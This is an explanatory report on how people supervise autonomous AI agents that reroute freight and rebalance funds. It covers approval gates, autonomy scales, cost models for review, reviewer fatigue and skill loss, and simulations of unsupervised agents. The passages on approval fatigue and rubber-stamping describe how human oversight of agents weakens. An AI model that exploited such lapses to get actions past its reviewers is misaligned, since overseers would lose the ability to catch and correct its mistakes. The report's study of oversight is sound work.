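# Human supervision of autonomous AI agents in supply chains and portfolio management

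## What the agents do and how a person can supervise them

An AI agent is software that chooses a series of actions, such as placing an order, and carries them out through tools. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Companies have begun to use agents in supply chains, the networks of suppliers, carriers and warehouses that bring goods to a buyer, and in portfolio management, which means managing a collection of investments for its owner.

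Software in both fields has long acted without human approval. Jeannette Song, who studies operations at Duke University, explains in Fuqua School of Business' *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt* that older supply chain automation followed fixed rules, such as reordering when stock falls below a target or stopping a machine when a known error appears. Such rules are fast and reliable but work poorly when conditions change. An agent instead reads new information, then works out and carries out a response that nobody specified in advance. A manager can check a reorder rule once and then leave it alone, but has to decide which of an agent's actions to review, when to review them, and what power to keep over them.

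*Agentic AI for Financial Applications* (Wu and Lepetit, 2026), a survey for the asset manager Amundi, sorts an agent's tools into three types. Retrieval tools look things up, computation tools calculate, and side-effect tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email or writing to another company's system. A wrong lookup does no damage until the agent acts on it with a side-effect tool. But agents commonly work in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result, so one task can involve many side effects, and a person supervising it has to know at which steps they occur.

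### Two running examples

For example, an importer may have 40 containers on a ship bound for a transshipment port, where they will transfer to a second ship. A rerouting agent reads ship positions, port schedules, carriers' messages, and the importer's stock levels and delivery dates. It predicts that the first ship will arrive two days late and that the containers will miss their connection. It writes to the carrier to confirm, retrieves other sailings, weighs their prices against the cost of running out of stock, picks one and books it. Then it cancels the old slots and changes the truck appointments and customs papers to match.

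A planner could step in at seven points. Before anything happens, the planner can set which shipments the agent watches, how long a delay must be to count, and which carriers the agent may use. When the alert comes, the planner can dismiss it as false. Once the carrier has replied, the planner can supply a fact missing from the data, such as that one customer does not mind waiting. The planner can add or remove options, and then approve, change or refuse the booking. After the booking, the planner usually has some time to cancel. Finally, the planner can read the record of the episode and adjust the settings.

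The second example is a $50 million fund with a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Share prices rise until shares make up 66% of the fund. A rebalancing agent reads prices and holdings and calculates that shares are six percentage points above target, which exceeds the fund's limit of five. It checks whether money due to enter or leave the fund would correct the imbalance. If not, it plans to sell $3 million of shares and buy $3 million of bonds. It splits these trades into small orders to avoid moving the price, sends them to a broker, and compares the completed trades with the plan.

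Here too a person can act early, by setting the target and how far the portfolio may drift from it, or by questioning the data, since one stale price can make the portfolio appear to have drifted when it has not. The fund's manager can postpone the trade, for example because a client plans a large withdrawal next week. The manager can also edit the list, approve or refuse it, halt unsent orders, and review the result afterwards. Once the exchange has matched an order with a buyer, the manager cannot cancel it, and the fund can only buy the shares back at the current price.

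### Three modes of supervision

In human-in-the-loop supervision, an action takes effect only after a person approves or sets it. The point where the action waits for that decision is called an approval gate. In human-on-the-loop supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches it, guides it or can stop it. In human-out-of-the-loop operation, nobody approves or watches actions as they happen, though someone may read the log later.

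An approval differs from a power to stop in what happens while the supervisor is away. The supervisor is in the loop if the 40 containers keep their old booking until he or she returns, but is at most on the loop if the agent sends the new booking anyway.

Published descriptions do not always use the terms this way. *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) describes a set of planning agents at a maker of packaged consumer goods. The agents detect that demand in one region is running ahead of plan, project a stockout within 14 days, and recommend moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse. Despite the article's title, this is human-in-the-loop supervision by the definitions above, because planners approve and execute the transfer. The change is that software now starts the analysis, where planners used to wait for a weekly or monthly review. That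 may well be valuable, but it does not show whether an agent can safely move stock by itself.

Some arrangements don't fit a single mode. Suppose the fund's manager approves the $3 million sale and the agent then sends 60 small orders. The manager is in the loop for the decision to sell but not for the individual orders. How much that matters depends on how specific the plan is. If it lists the securities, the amounts and the worst acceptable price, the agent chooses little besides timing. If the plan is only to "return the fund to target", the agent also chooses which shares to sell, and the manager has approved only a goal. The three modes therefore describe how a particular action is supervised, and one agent can work under all three on the same day.

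Whether guidance every few days is enough depends on how often the agent acts. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes two ways to supervise an agent that orders stock using a conventional ordering algorithm. In the first, the agent proposes an order with its reasons, a person may comment, and the agent issues a revised order. In the second, the agent orders by itself each period but follows any strategic guidance a human supervisor has put at the top of its input. The second arrangement is human-on-the-loop, at least for actions that the guidance can still affect. If the agent orders once a week and the supervisor writes every three days, each order reflects recent advice. If a rebalancing agent trades every hour the market is open, it makes about twenty trades between messages. Unless somebody can also see and stop those trades, they are human-out-of-the-loop in practice. In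 the first arrangement, if the revised order goes out without another review, the person has commented on the proposal but has not approved the final order.

A person who can veto an action within ten minutes is on the loop, because the action goes ahead if they don't respond. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Institute for Supply Management, 2026) proposes dividing decisions into three zones. Low-risk, familiar actions proceed, moderately risky or unfamiliar ones pause briefly for a quick confirmation, and high-risk or very unfamiliar ones wait for a person to review them. The middle zone keeps a person in the loop because the action needs their approval. This confirmation could look almost identical to a veto window on a screen, but when nobody is at the desk, an action that needs confirmation is held up, while one with a veto window goes ahead unsupervised.

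The ten-minute window could start after the agent books a container, provided the carrier accepts cancellations. For a trade, the agent has to wait until the window ends before it sends the order, and the price can move in the meantime.

Being "on the loop" also covers more than one kind of work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how people oversee agents in scientific research, distinguishes post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. Monitoring and steering both fit human-on-the-loop supervision. Auditing is compatible with leaving people out of the loop altogether. It can improve future trades, but it happens too late to stop the trades it reviews.

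### Autonomy, authority, speed and reversibility

People who call an agent highly autonomous may mean that it acts without asking, that its owner lets it do a great deal, or that it could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. It helps to distinguish these meanings.

An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person's involvement. Its authority is how much its owner allows it to do, including which tools it has, how many containers it may move, and how many dollars it may trade. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with access only to a calculator. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency but low autonomy.

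A fund that caps its agent at $100,000 of trades a day reduces the agent's authority without adding any approvals. The cap is a hard limit if ordinary code outside the model enforces it and neither the agent nor the person at the screen can let a trade exceed it. A fund that requires approval for every trade reduces its agent's autonomy but not its authority.

Some published scales combine the range of tasks an agent does with how little oversight it has. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites a scale on which the lowest level means one automated task, the next a range of tasks, and the highest all tasks without oversight or control. An agent that does only one task without oversight, such as rebalancing a single fund, has no obvious place on this scale.

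How quickly harm grows depends more on the business than on the agent. A mistaken container booking usually gets worse over hours or days, as people arrange trucks and customs papers for it and the sailing date approaches. An agent that repeatedly sends the same sell order can do its damage in seconds, so a weekly review that might be tolerable for container bookings would be useless for trading.

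Actions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. The importer may be able to cancel a booking for a fee until the carrier's deadline, but not once the ship has sailed with the containers. A fund can immediately reverse an executed trade by trading the other way, but it keeps the loss from any price change and pays the trading costs twice. Slow harm can therefore be harder to undo than fast harm. Whether a human check is worthwhile depends on both the speed and the reversibility of the harm, which can't be inferred from an agent's level of autonomy.

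### Control, oversight and levels of autonomy

Operations researchers were working on a version of this problem before language-model agents arrived. In *Digital Operations*, Boute and Van Mieghem (2021) assess a company by its digitization, its automation and how "smart" its execution is. Automation replaces manual work, while smarter execution can help people do that work better. In conference slides from the same year, Boute (2021) turns this into two choices: whether a human or a machine does the task, and whether rules or algorithms control the process. A machine that reorders at a fixed stock level is automated but not smart, and a planner who follows an algorithm's recommendation has smart control without full automation. The rerouting agent combines automation with smart control, which Boute and Van Mieghem's subtitle calls "autonomous automation".

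Boute also describes four steps for a digital control tower, a system that tracks a whole supply network. The tower first makes events visible, then sends alerts, then recommends decisions but leaves users to make them, and finally runs the network through intelligent agents without human intervention. The move from the third step to the fourth replaces human control, in which a person makes the decisions that the process carries out, with human oversight. Under oversight, the machine makes the decisions, but a person remains responsible for how the process performs and sets its targets, reads its results, and takes it out of service if necessary.

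*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) builds a framework for that kind of oversight from control theory, which studies how systems measure and correct their own output. Applied to the fund, the theory gives two loops. In the inner loop, the agent compares the portfolio with its target and trades to remove the difference. In the outer loop, a person compares the agent's results with the fund's goals and changes the tolerated drift, the limits or the agent itself. Someone who approves each trade works in the inner loop. The outer loop needs different information and can run much more slowly, which is one reason a company should not expect its trade approvers to do both jobs by default.

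Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale of five levels, each named after the user's role. They treat the level as a design decision, so a very capable agent can still work at a low level. The table applies their levels to the two running examples and adds the mode of supervision each level implies.

| Level and role of the user | Rerouting agent | Rebalancing agent | Mode of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
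| 1. Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Summarises schedules when the planner asks | Computes weights when the manager asks | In the loop |
| 2. Collaborator: shares planning and work, can take over | Rebooks routine cargo while the planner handles key customers | Trades the bonds while the manager trades the shares | In the loop for the person's share, on the loop for the agent's |
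| 3. Consultant: gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Asks which customers can wait, then books | Asks about coming withdrawals, then trades | Mostly on the loop |
| 4. Approver: signs off on specified actions and resolves blockers | Asks only above a set cost | Asks only above a set trade size | In the loop for those actions, on or out of it for the rest |
| 5. Observer: reads logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Makes every booking | Makes every trade | On the loop if someone is watching, otherwise out of it |

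For a business, most of the problems arise at the fourth level. Feng and colleagues say its open questions include how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and how an agent can reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A dollar threshold does not fully answer the second question, because a cheap booking can still strand a critical part. At the fifth level, they see a possible case for leaving people out when the information is so complex that human intervention makes results worse.

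Their definition of a user covers whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A rebalancing agent that seeks approval from a second agent would therefore be at level 4 with no human involved. In an investment firm, the person with the power to stop trading may be a risk officer who made no request of the agent and so does not count as a user.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, nevertheless adopts the scale. It traces the idea of graduated levels back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

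### What is running in late 2026

The product closest to the rerouting agent is the AI Ocean Exceptions Agent, which project44 (2026), a seller of software for tracking and managing shipments, launched on March 2, 2026. The agent monitors containers that change ships. When it detects a risk that they will miss the connection, it contacts carriers, retrieves later sailings and presents its findings to an analyst. The analyst makes the final booking decision, but no one approves the agent's messages to carriers. According to the company's own figures from early deployments, the agent's work takes under five minutes where analysts needed hours, and it spots the risk up to 35 hours before carriers' standard status updates.

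Agents at C.H. Robinson, a large American logistics company, complete more of the work themselves, though on smaller decisions. In January 2026, the company announced agents that track down missed pickups of freight that shares a truck with other customers' goods and work out how to keep it moving (C.H. Robinson, 2026). By March 12, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported hundreds of connected agents, which quoted prices in 32 seconds, processed orders in 90 seconds and arranged appointments across 42,000 locations. It also found that on-time pickup was 7% better on average for truckload shipments whose orders and appointments AI handled. This is a correlation, and the agents may have handled easier shipments. The announcement gives no figure for how often an employee approves or corrects an agent.

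In October C.H. Robinson extended its agents to ocean freight, air freight and customs work. According to ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026), the agents had produced over 80,000 quotes for more than 3,600 customers and cut the time for an ocean quote from up to three days to two or three minutes. Most of this work is pricing rather than routing, so a mistake can cost the company money but does not misdirect freight.

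Announcements can make the field look further along than it is. On April 8, 2026, project44 (2026) described a portfolio of agents in the present tense, including one that initiates responses to disruptions and one that books slots at loading docks. FreightWaves' *Project44 unveils fleet of AI agents at customer event Decision44* (2026) reported that staff told customers the next day that the freight procurement agent was available, the slot-booking agent would arrive in June, and workflows joining several agents would follow in July. A product manager at the event said that only 13% of logistics professionals report measurable value from AI so far. S&P Global (2025) had found the same mix of finished and unfinished products the previous autumn. FourKites, a competitor of project44, had built sets of agents and the shipping line Maersk had launched a customs tool, while the software company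 WiseTech was still building its agents. Song describes networks that reroute shipments by themselves as the next phase.

In portfolio management, the split is between retail customers and institutions. Retail customers can already have AI assistants trade for them. Coinbase has offered this since June 2026 (The News International, *Your AI agent can now trade your money*, 2026), and the German broker Scalable Capital also offers it (Hong, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, August 2026).

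The most ambitious account for institutions is *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026), published in the Financial Analysts Journal on November 30. It describes a design for agents that handle asset allocation, the division of a fund among kinds of investment. In the working-paper version, about fifty agents forecast returns, construct portfolios, and criticise and vote on one another's proposals. The whole system is governed by the client's investment policy statement, which sets the fund's goals and limits. CFA Institute's commentary on that version, also titled *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), argues that the gap between research prototype and production system is larger than the paper acknowledges. It warns that one misreading of the policy statement could affect every later step, and that agents built on the same model may agree too readily for their votes to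 be independent checks. On this view, the human overseer still needs to take an active part.

Wu and Lepetit similarly conclude from the literature of 2024 to 2026 that current financial deployments still need human-in-the-loop verification. They judge that invented facts and results that nobody can reproduce often limit autonomy more than the way the agents are connected.

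## Theory: when a human check is worth its cost

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions takes time on every action, but it prevents a loss only when the action is wrong and the person notices. The model below compares the time spent with the losses prevented. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result.

### A cost model for approval

Approval pays when:

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × G

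The left side is the average loss that approval prevents, where p is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and L is the loss if a wrong action goes through. On the right, c is the cost of the reviewer's time and w is the cost of the delay. The last term covers good actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake, where f is the share of good actions blocked and G is the company's loss from blocking one.

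Suppose the rerouting agent proposes moving some containers to another ship. It is wrong 2% of the time, the planner catches 60% of its mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs $40,000 because a factory runs out of parts. Requiring the planner's approval then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $480 per booking. The planner's time costs $15 for a quarter of an hour, and the delay costs $100 because the cheapest slots sell out. The planner also blocks 5% of good bookings, at $2,000 each, which adds an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $98. Approval is worth having because its total cost of $213 per booking is less than the $480 it saves.

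If the planner catches only 20% of mistakes, approval prevents $160 in losses per booking and costs more than it saves. It breaks even at a catch rate of about 27%. Blocking too many good bookings can also make approval a net loss. If the planner catches 60% of mistakes but blocks 20% of good bookings, approval costs the importer $507 per booking and prevents the same $480 in losses. For a parcel with an L of $200, a 60% catch rate saves $2.40, which doesn't cover the planner's time.

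The fund can use the same arithmetic to decide where to put an approval gate. Assume that the rebalancing agent is also wrong 2% of the time, that the manager catches 60% of its mistakes, and that a wrong trade loses 2% of its value. Reviewing the whole $3 million sale then prevents an average loss of $720. If the agent splits the sale into 60 equal orders, reviewing one of them prevents an average loss of only $12, but costs $15 of the manager's time. Under these assumptions, the manager should review the plan as a whole rather than each order.

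L is the loss that the approval gate prevents, which can be much smaller than the loss if nobody ever notices the error. If the importer would reliably notice a wrong booking in time to cancel it for $500, L is $500 and approval prevents an average loss of only $6.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyses a simpler version of this choice, in which the agent should hand a case to a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds the labour cost divided by the error cost. If labour costs $15 and an error costs $40,000, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1 in 2,700. This rule assumes that the person is always right and that waiting costs nothing. With the fallible planner and the delay in the example above, the threshold is about 1 in 110. A company that assumes a perfect reviewer will therefore ask for many reviews that aren't worth their cost.

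Either rule requires an estimate of p, which the agent may not estimate well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as whether hotel guests kept their bookings. The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but the accuracy implied by their willingness to act without help ranged from 76% to 97%. After one small model was fine-tuned to work through the costs, its choices about when to ask were almost perfect when its input included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, about 84% of its choices were right. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the eight and may estimate their own accuracy better, but a company would still be wise to estimate p from its own records.

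The cost model also treats each action separately, although an agent may build later actions on an earlier mistake, as when it arranges trucks for a wrong booking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. If mistakes do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing, depending on whether the harm per action exceeds the cost of a review. If they do spread, it can be best to review only some actions, such as about a fifth of them in one example where the harm is a third of the review cost. Checking a sample of parcels may therefore be worthwhile even when checking any single parcel isn't, if the sample reveals a mistake the agent keeps repeating.

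### Watching instead of approving

If a fault does damage at a steady rate, the total loss is that rate multiplied by the time a human supervisor takes to notice and stop it. If a faulty trading agent loses $5,000 a minute and the manager needs 12 minutes to stop it, the fund loses $60,000. A hard limit that halts the agent after it loses $20,000 would stop it in four minutes. With that limit in place, the manager reduces the loss from this fault only by stopping the agent in under four minutes.

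The limit works only if the code can measure the loss. If the agent is selling the wrong shares at fair prices, the measured loss may be close to zero, and it may take a person to see the mistake. Stopping the agent also leaves the fund with the positions the agent has already created, which can keep losing money.

When harm builds slowly, reviewing an agent's actions afterward can cost less than approving them beforehand. Suppose a wrong container booking costs $200 for each hour it stands, the importer can still cancel it, and a planner reviews new bookings about six hours after the agent makes them. If the planner still catches 60% of mistakes, each one caught costs $1,200, or about $14 averaged over all bookings. In return, the importer avoids the $100 cost of delaying each booking for approval. This advantage disappears if the ship sails before the planner reviews the booking.

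### Staffing the reviews

The cost model helps a company decide whether one more review is worthwhile, but the company also needs enough people to do the reviews. Suppose a logistics company's agents send 600 simple cases a day for approval, and each takes four minutes to review. That is 40 hours of work, which fills five eight-hour shifts with no breaks. If cases arrive in bunches, as they would when a storm closes a port, a queue forms and the cost of delay rises for every case in it.

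With only three reviewers, the company can review 360 cases properly or give each of the 600 less than two and a half minutes. Reviewing all 600 probably lowers the catch rate, even though it looks like complete supervision in an audit.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem with 125 actions proposed by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Each further review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who had to check everything let through 39% of the dangerous actions. When software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 72% of actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, including those the software had wrongly allowed. With a capacity of ten, 69% got through when the reviewer checked everything and 56% at the software's best setting.

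Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people, but the simulation shows what a company would need to know about its own reviewers. If the planner in the example above began the day catching 60% of mistakes and lost two percentage points with each review after the fiftieth, approving container bookings would start to cost more than it saves at about the 67th review.

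### Why the catch rate is not constant

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a more detailed fatigue curve. Their simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then declines with each further case and recovers overnight. They train a system to account for the expert's workload when deciding who should classify an image, so it may send a hard case to the expert only when the expert is fresh. In their simulations, this is more accurate than methods that assume the expert's performance is constant. As with Turan's reviewer, though, the human performance comes from an equation.

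Even a fresh reviewer may have little reason to look closely. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's answer or work the problem out. If working it out takes effort, accepting the AI's answer can be rational even when the person's own answer would be more accurate. The choice depends on how much the person gains from being right. A missed connection may cost the importer $40,000 and the planner nothing, while a slow review delays the planner's other work. Telling the planner to be careful wouldn't change this incentive. To correct it, *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

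Experience with a good agent can also make people check less. In *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a person starts from a stated error rate and revises their estimate after each result. The more reliable the assistant seems, the less likely the person is to check, so a warning about errors has less effect if none appear. If an agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, a planner has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing 50 in a row without a mistake.

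This means d can fall because p falls. Suppose a new version of the rerouting agent makes half as many mistakes, and the planner, now more relaxed, catches 40% of them instead of 60%. Average losses from missed mistakes still drop, from $320 to $240 per booking. But approval now prevents only $160 in losses per booking, which is less than it costs, even though the approval gate itself hasn't changed.

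*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model in which workers put less effort into finding useful information when an AI often makes the decision. In that model, a firm may do best to leave the decision with its workers even when the AI predicts better, or to invest less in the AI's reliability. This makes sense only if the workers' information is valuable. For example, a planner who phones customers might learn which deliveries can wait, but someone who sees only the agent's screen has little to add.

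### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower decline that affects the supervisor's skills, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they regard human operators as unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

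Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to see what the process was doing, but someone called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

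Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that the company had installed because it makes better decisions than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. So a fund manager can check a list of trades against the fund's limits, but usually can't repeat the agent's calculation.

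The half-hour limit applies most directly to watching. An approver regularly has something to do, although reviewing a hundred harmless requests can be as dull as watching. The loss of skill affects both watchers and approvers. A planner who has approved bookings for two years may have forgotten which carriers are flexible about deadlines, and would discover this only when the agent stopped working.

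Several of Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a process fails. The system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. People can handle slower failures if they practise on the real process or a simulator. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems may require the most training, because operators so rarely get to intervene. The model should also include the days operators spend keeping up their skills, since c covers only the minutes spent on a review.

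### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the premise that agents need supervision while they work, because agents can take costly or irreversible actions by mistake, reviews of finished output miss some errors, and nobody can test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might choose.

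However, the supervisor is often the user who wants the task done. That user has to grant permissions, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee its consequences. After many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. An agent also produces reasoning, plans, tool calls and messages between its components faster than people can follow them.

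To judge even one request properly, a supervisor needs expert knowledge and must remember what the agent has done so far. This is demanding, so people take shortcuts. They tend to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias), and they drift towards any answer they see before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces make this worse because they are organised around how the agent works instead of what the supervisor needs to know.

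These premises explain why a catch rate might start low, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it then falls further. People who rely on automation have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, so experts lose those skills and beginners may never acquire them. Developers also often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If they train agents on approvals from tired people, they may reward confident plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken the next round of reviews.

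Some of these steps have stronger support than others. The ones about workload and bias draw on decades of automation research. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of a lasting decline in people who use AI partly on users' own accounts and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people who approve bookings or trades get worse at catching errors over the months. Mitchell and colleagues infer the training loop as a possibility, and it requires a developer that trains on approvals. Even without these two later steps, a company would have good reason to doubt that its reviewers catch many errors.

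Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while a person has to authorise an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The distinction between search engines and agents is fair for someone following a long task live, but weaker for a planner with an hour to consider one booking, which is much closer to judging a document.

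Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but note that explanations can be wrong and can sway the reader. Companies also need measures such as shifts, rotation and regular practice without the agent, because screen design can't give tired reviewers a break.

The third view is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the same worn-down people. But a particular check can lose its value before the agent is perfect. In the container example, approval is no longer worth its cost once the agent is wrong less than about 0.9% of the time. This version of the objection seems harder to answer, at least for actions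 whose potential loss is modest and well understood.

One of their remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This would measure d directly. An approval rate in a log cannot, because a high rate could mean either a good agent or a careless reviewer. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company could limit this loss of trust by planting errors rarely and revealing each one right after the reviewer's decision.

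### Why a supervisor may never learn how good the machine is

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023) that a supervisor can fail to learn from experience how far to trust an agent, even when applying the rules of probability to every result they see.

In their example, a doctor decides whether patients need a biopsy. The doctor has an opinion about each patient and also sees a machine's recommendation. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who doesn't know which and keeps a running estimate of the chance that it is better. Only a biopsy shows whether the machine was right, so without one the doctor's estimate doesn't change.

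Suppose the machine is better and the doctor has come to trust it. The doctor now performs biopsies only when the machine recommends them, and so sees its correct and false alarms but never learns when it was right to advise against a biopsy. If the disease is rare, false alarms can outweigh correct ones even for a good machine, and the doctor's trust falls. The doctor then goes back to following their own opinion. This means performing biopsies on some patients when the machine advises against it, so the doctor also sees cases where that advice was right, and trust recovers. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that this cycle never ends when the disease is rarer than a certain threshold. When it is more common, the doctor eventually learns that the machine is better.

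A worse machine can mislead the doctor in a different way. If the disease is common enough, most of the biopsies the machine recommends find it, and the doctor never sees the cases the machine missed. Depending on chance, the doctor may become certain that the worse machine is the better one.

Frequent overriding may therefore mean only that a supervisor sees the wrong sample of results. It doesn't prove prejudice against machines, as de Véricourt points out in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*.

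The same problem arises when a planner decides whether to open a shipment that an agent has flagged as faulty, because the planner can't tell whether the agent was right without opening it. Rerouting and trading often give better feedback, because the planner can look up when a rejected ship arrived and the fund manager can see what happened to the price of shares the agent wanted to sell. But somebody has to record the refused proposals and check what happened. De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that the doctor does learn the truth by deciding alone and comparing the machine's recommendation with the result of every biopsy. A company can do much the same by running an agent alongside its planners before it lets them see the agent's advice, although it gets no benefit from a better agent in the meantime.

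### Why the best decision is not always the best advice

People who supervise an agent usually accept some of its proposals and reject others. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) ask how an algorithm's recommendations should account for this. At each step in their model, the person follows the algorithm with probability θ, which represents their compliance, and otherwise does what they have always done.

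When a person follows an algorithm's advice only some of the time, the result can be worse than both the person's old results and the algorithm's. In one example, the old policy avoids a certain situation and earns 0.50, while the algorithm's policy enters that situation, handles it well and earns 0.55. A person who follows the algorithm into the situation and then reverts to habit handles it badly. At a compliance of about one half, the combination earns only 0.27, and it earns less than the old policy until compliance exceeds 95%.

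The fund could have the same problem. The agent plans to sell $3 million of shares and buy $3 million of bonds, and submits the two trades for approval separately. If the manager approves the sale but delays the purchase, the fund holds $3 million in cash, which neither the agent nor the manager would have chosen at the start. A single approval for both trades avoids this.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any level of partial compliance, there are problems in which the policy that would be best if fully followed does worse than the old policy by an arbitrarily large amount. If the algorithm accounts for partial compliance when it chooses its advice, the result is never worse than the old policy, and more compliance never hurts. This requires a reasonable estimate of how often people comply and what they do otherwise.

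In a simulation of a machine that wears out, the ideal policy is to repair it fairly early. If operators never repair the machine when they ignore advice, always recommending the ideal policy loses up to 13.34% compared with advice adjusted for how often they comply. This loss disappears once compliance reaches 88%. If operators who ignore advice repair the machine only after it breaks, the loss is at most about 4%. The loss therefore depends on what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it. A company can find out both from its records of past overrides.

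When decisions are independent, partial compliance lowers the benefit of advice but does not change which advice is best. A planner handling unrelated shipments is close to this case. In managing stock levels or a portfolio, each order or trade changes the starting position for the next decision, so the decisions are not independent.

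## Simulations: how agents perform when nobody supervises them

The cost model for approval requires estimates of how often an unsupervised agent is wrong and how much its mistakes cost. Few companies would want to get these estimates by leaving an agent alone with real orders, but researchers can get them safely in a simulation. They can also repeat exactly the same situation to see how much an agent's results vary when nothing else changes.

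### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a beer supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how many cases to order from the supplier above. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. The players try to keep the chain's total cost low, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

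Customers buy four cases of beer a week at first, then eight. People often handle even this small change badly. A retailer runs short, orders extra, sees nothing arrive, and orders extra again, forgetting the beer already on its way. The wholesaler then faces a bigger jump than the retailer did and overreacts too. The swings in orders grow as they pass from retailer up to factory, which is called the bullwhip effect.

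Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents. Each agent saw its own stock, backlog, latest delivery and incoming order, and chose how many cases to buy. The agents played 30 times in each setup. Long and colleagues compared the agents' costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech, made up of more than 100 students, who had played under the same conditions.

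In the best setup, the agents' average cost was 80% below the students'. In this setup, a central program sent every agent a record of what the public had bought that week, and a cap limited what each agent could spend. With neither aid, agents using the same model still had costs 77% lower than the students'.

The 80% figure depends heavily on a few bad student teams. The paper's appendix lists 12 teams that played for 20 weeks. Long and colleagues drop one with a cost of $208,920 and average the rest to get $3,207. Four of the remaining teams spent between $4,700 and $8,800, while the median team spent $1,735 and the best $695.50. The agents averaged $652, 62% less than the median team and 6% less than the best one, which is still a strong result for a model that nobody had trained to play.

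It is less clear which model achieved it, because the text credits Qwen-3 4B, released in 2025, while the table containing the $652 lists the older Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Both are very small by current standards.

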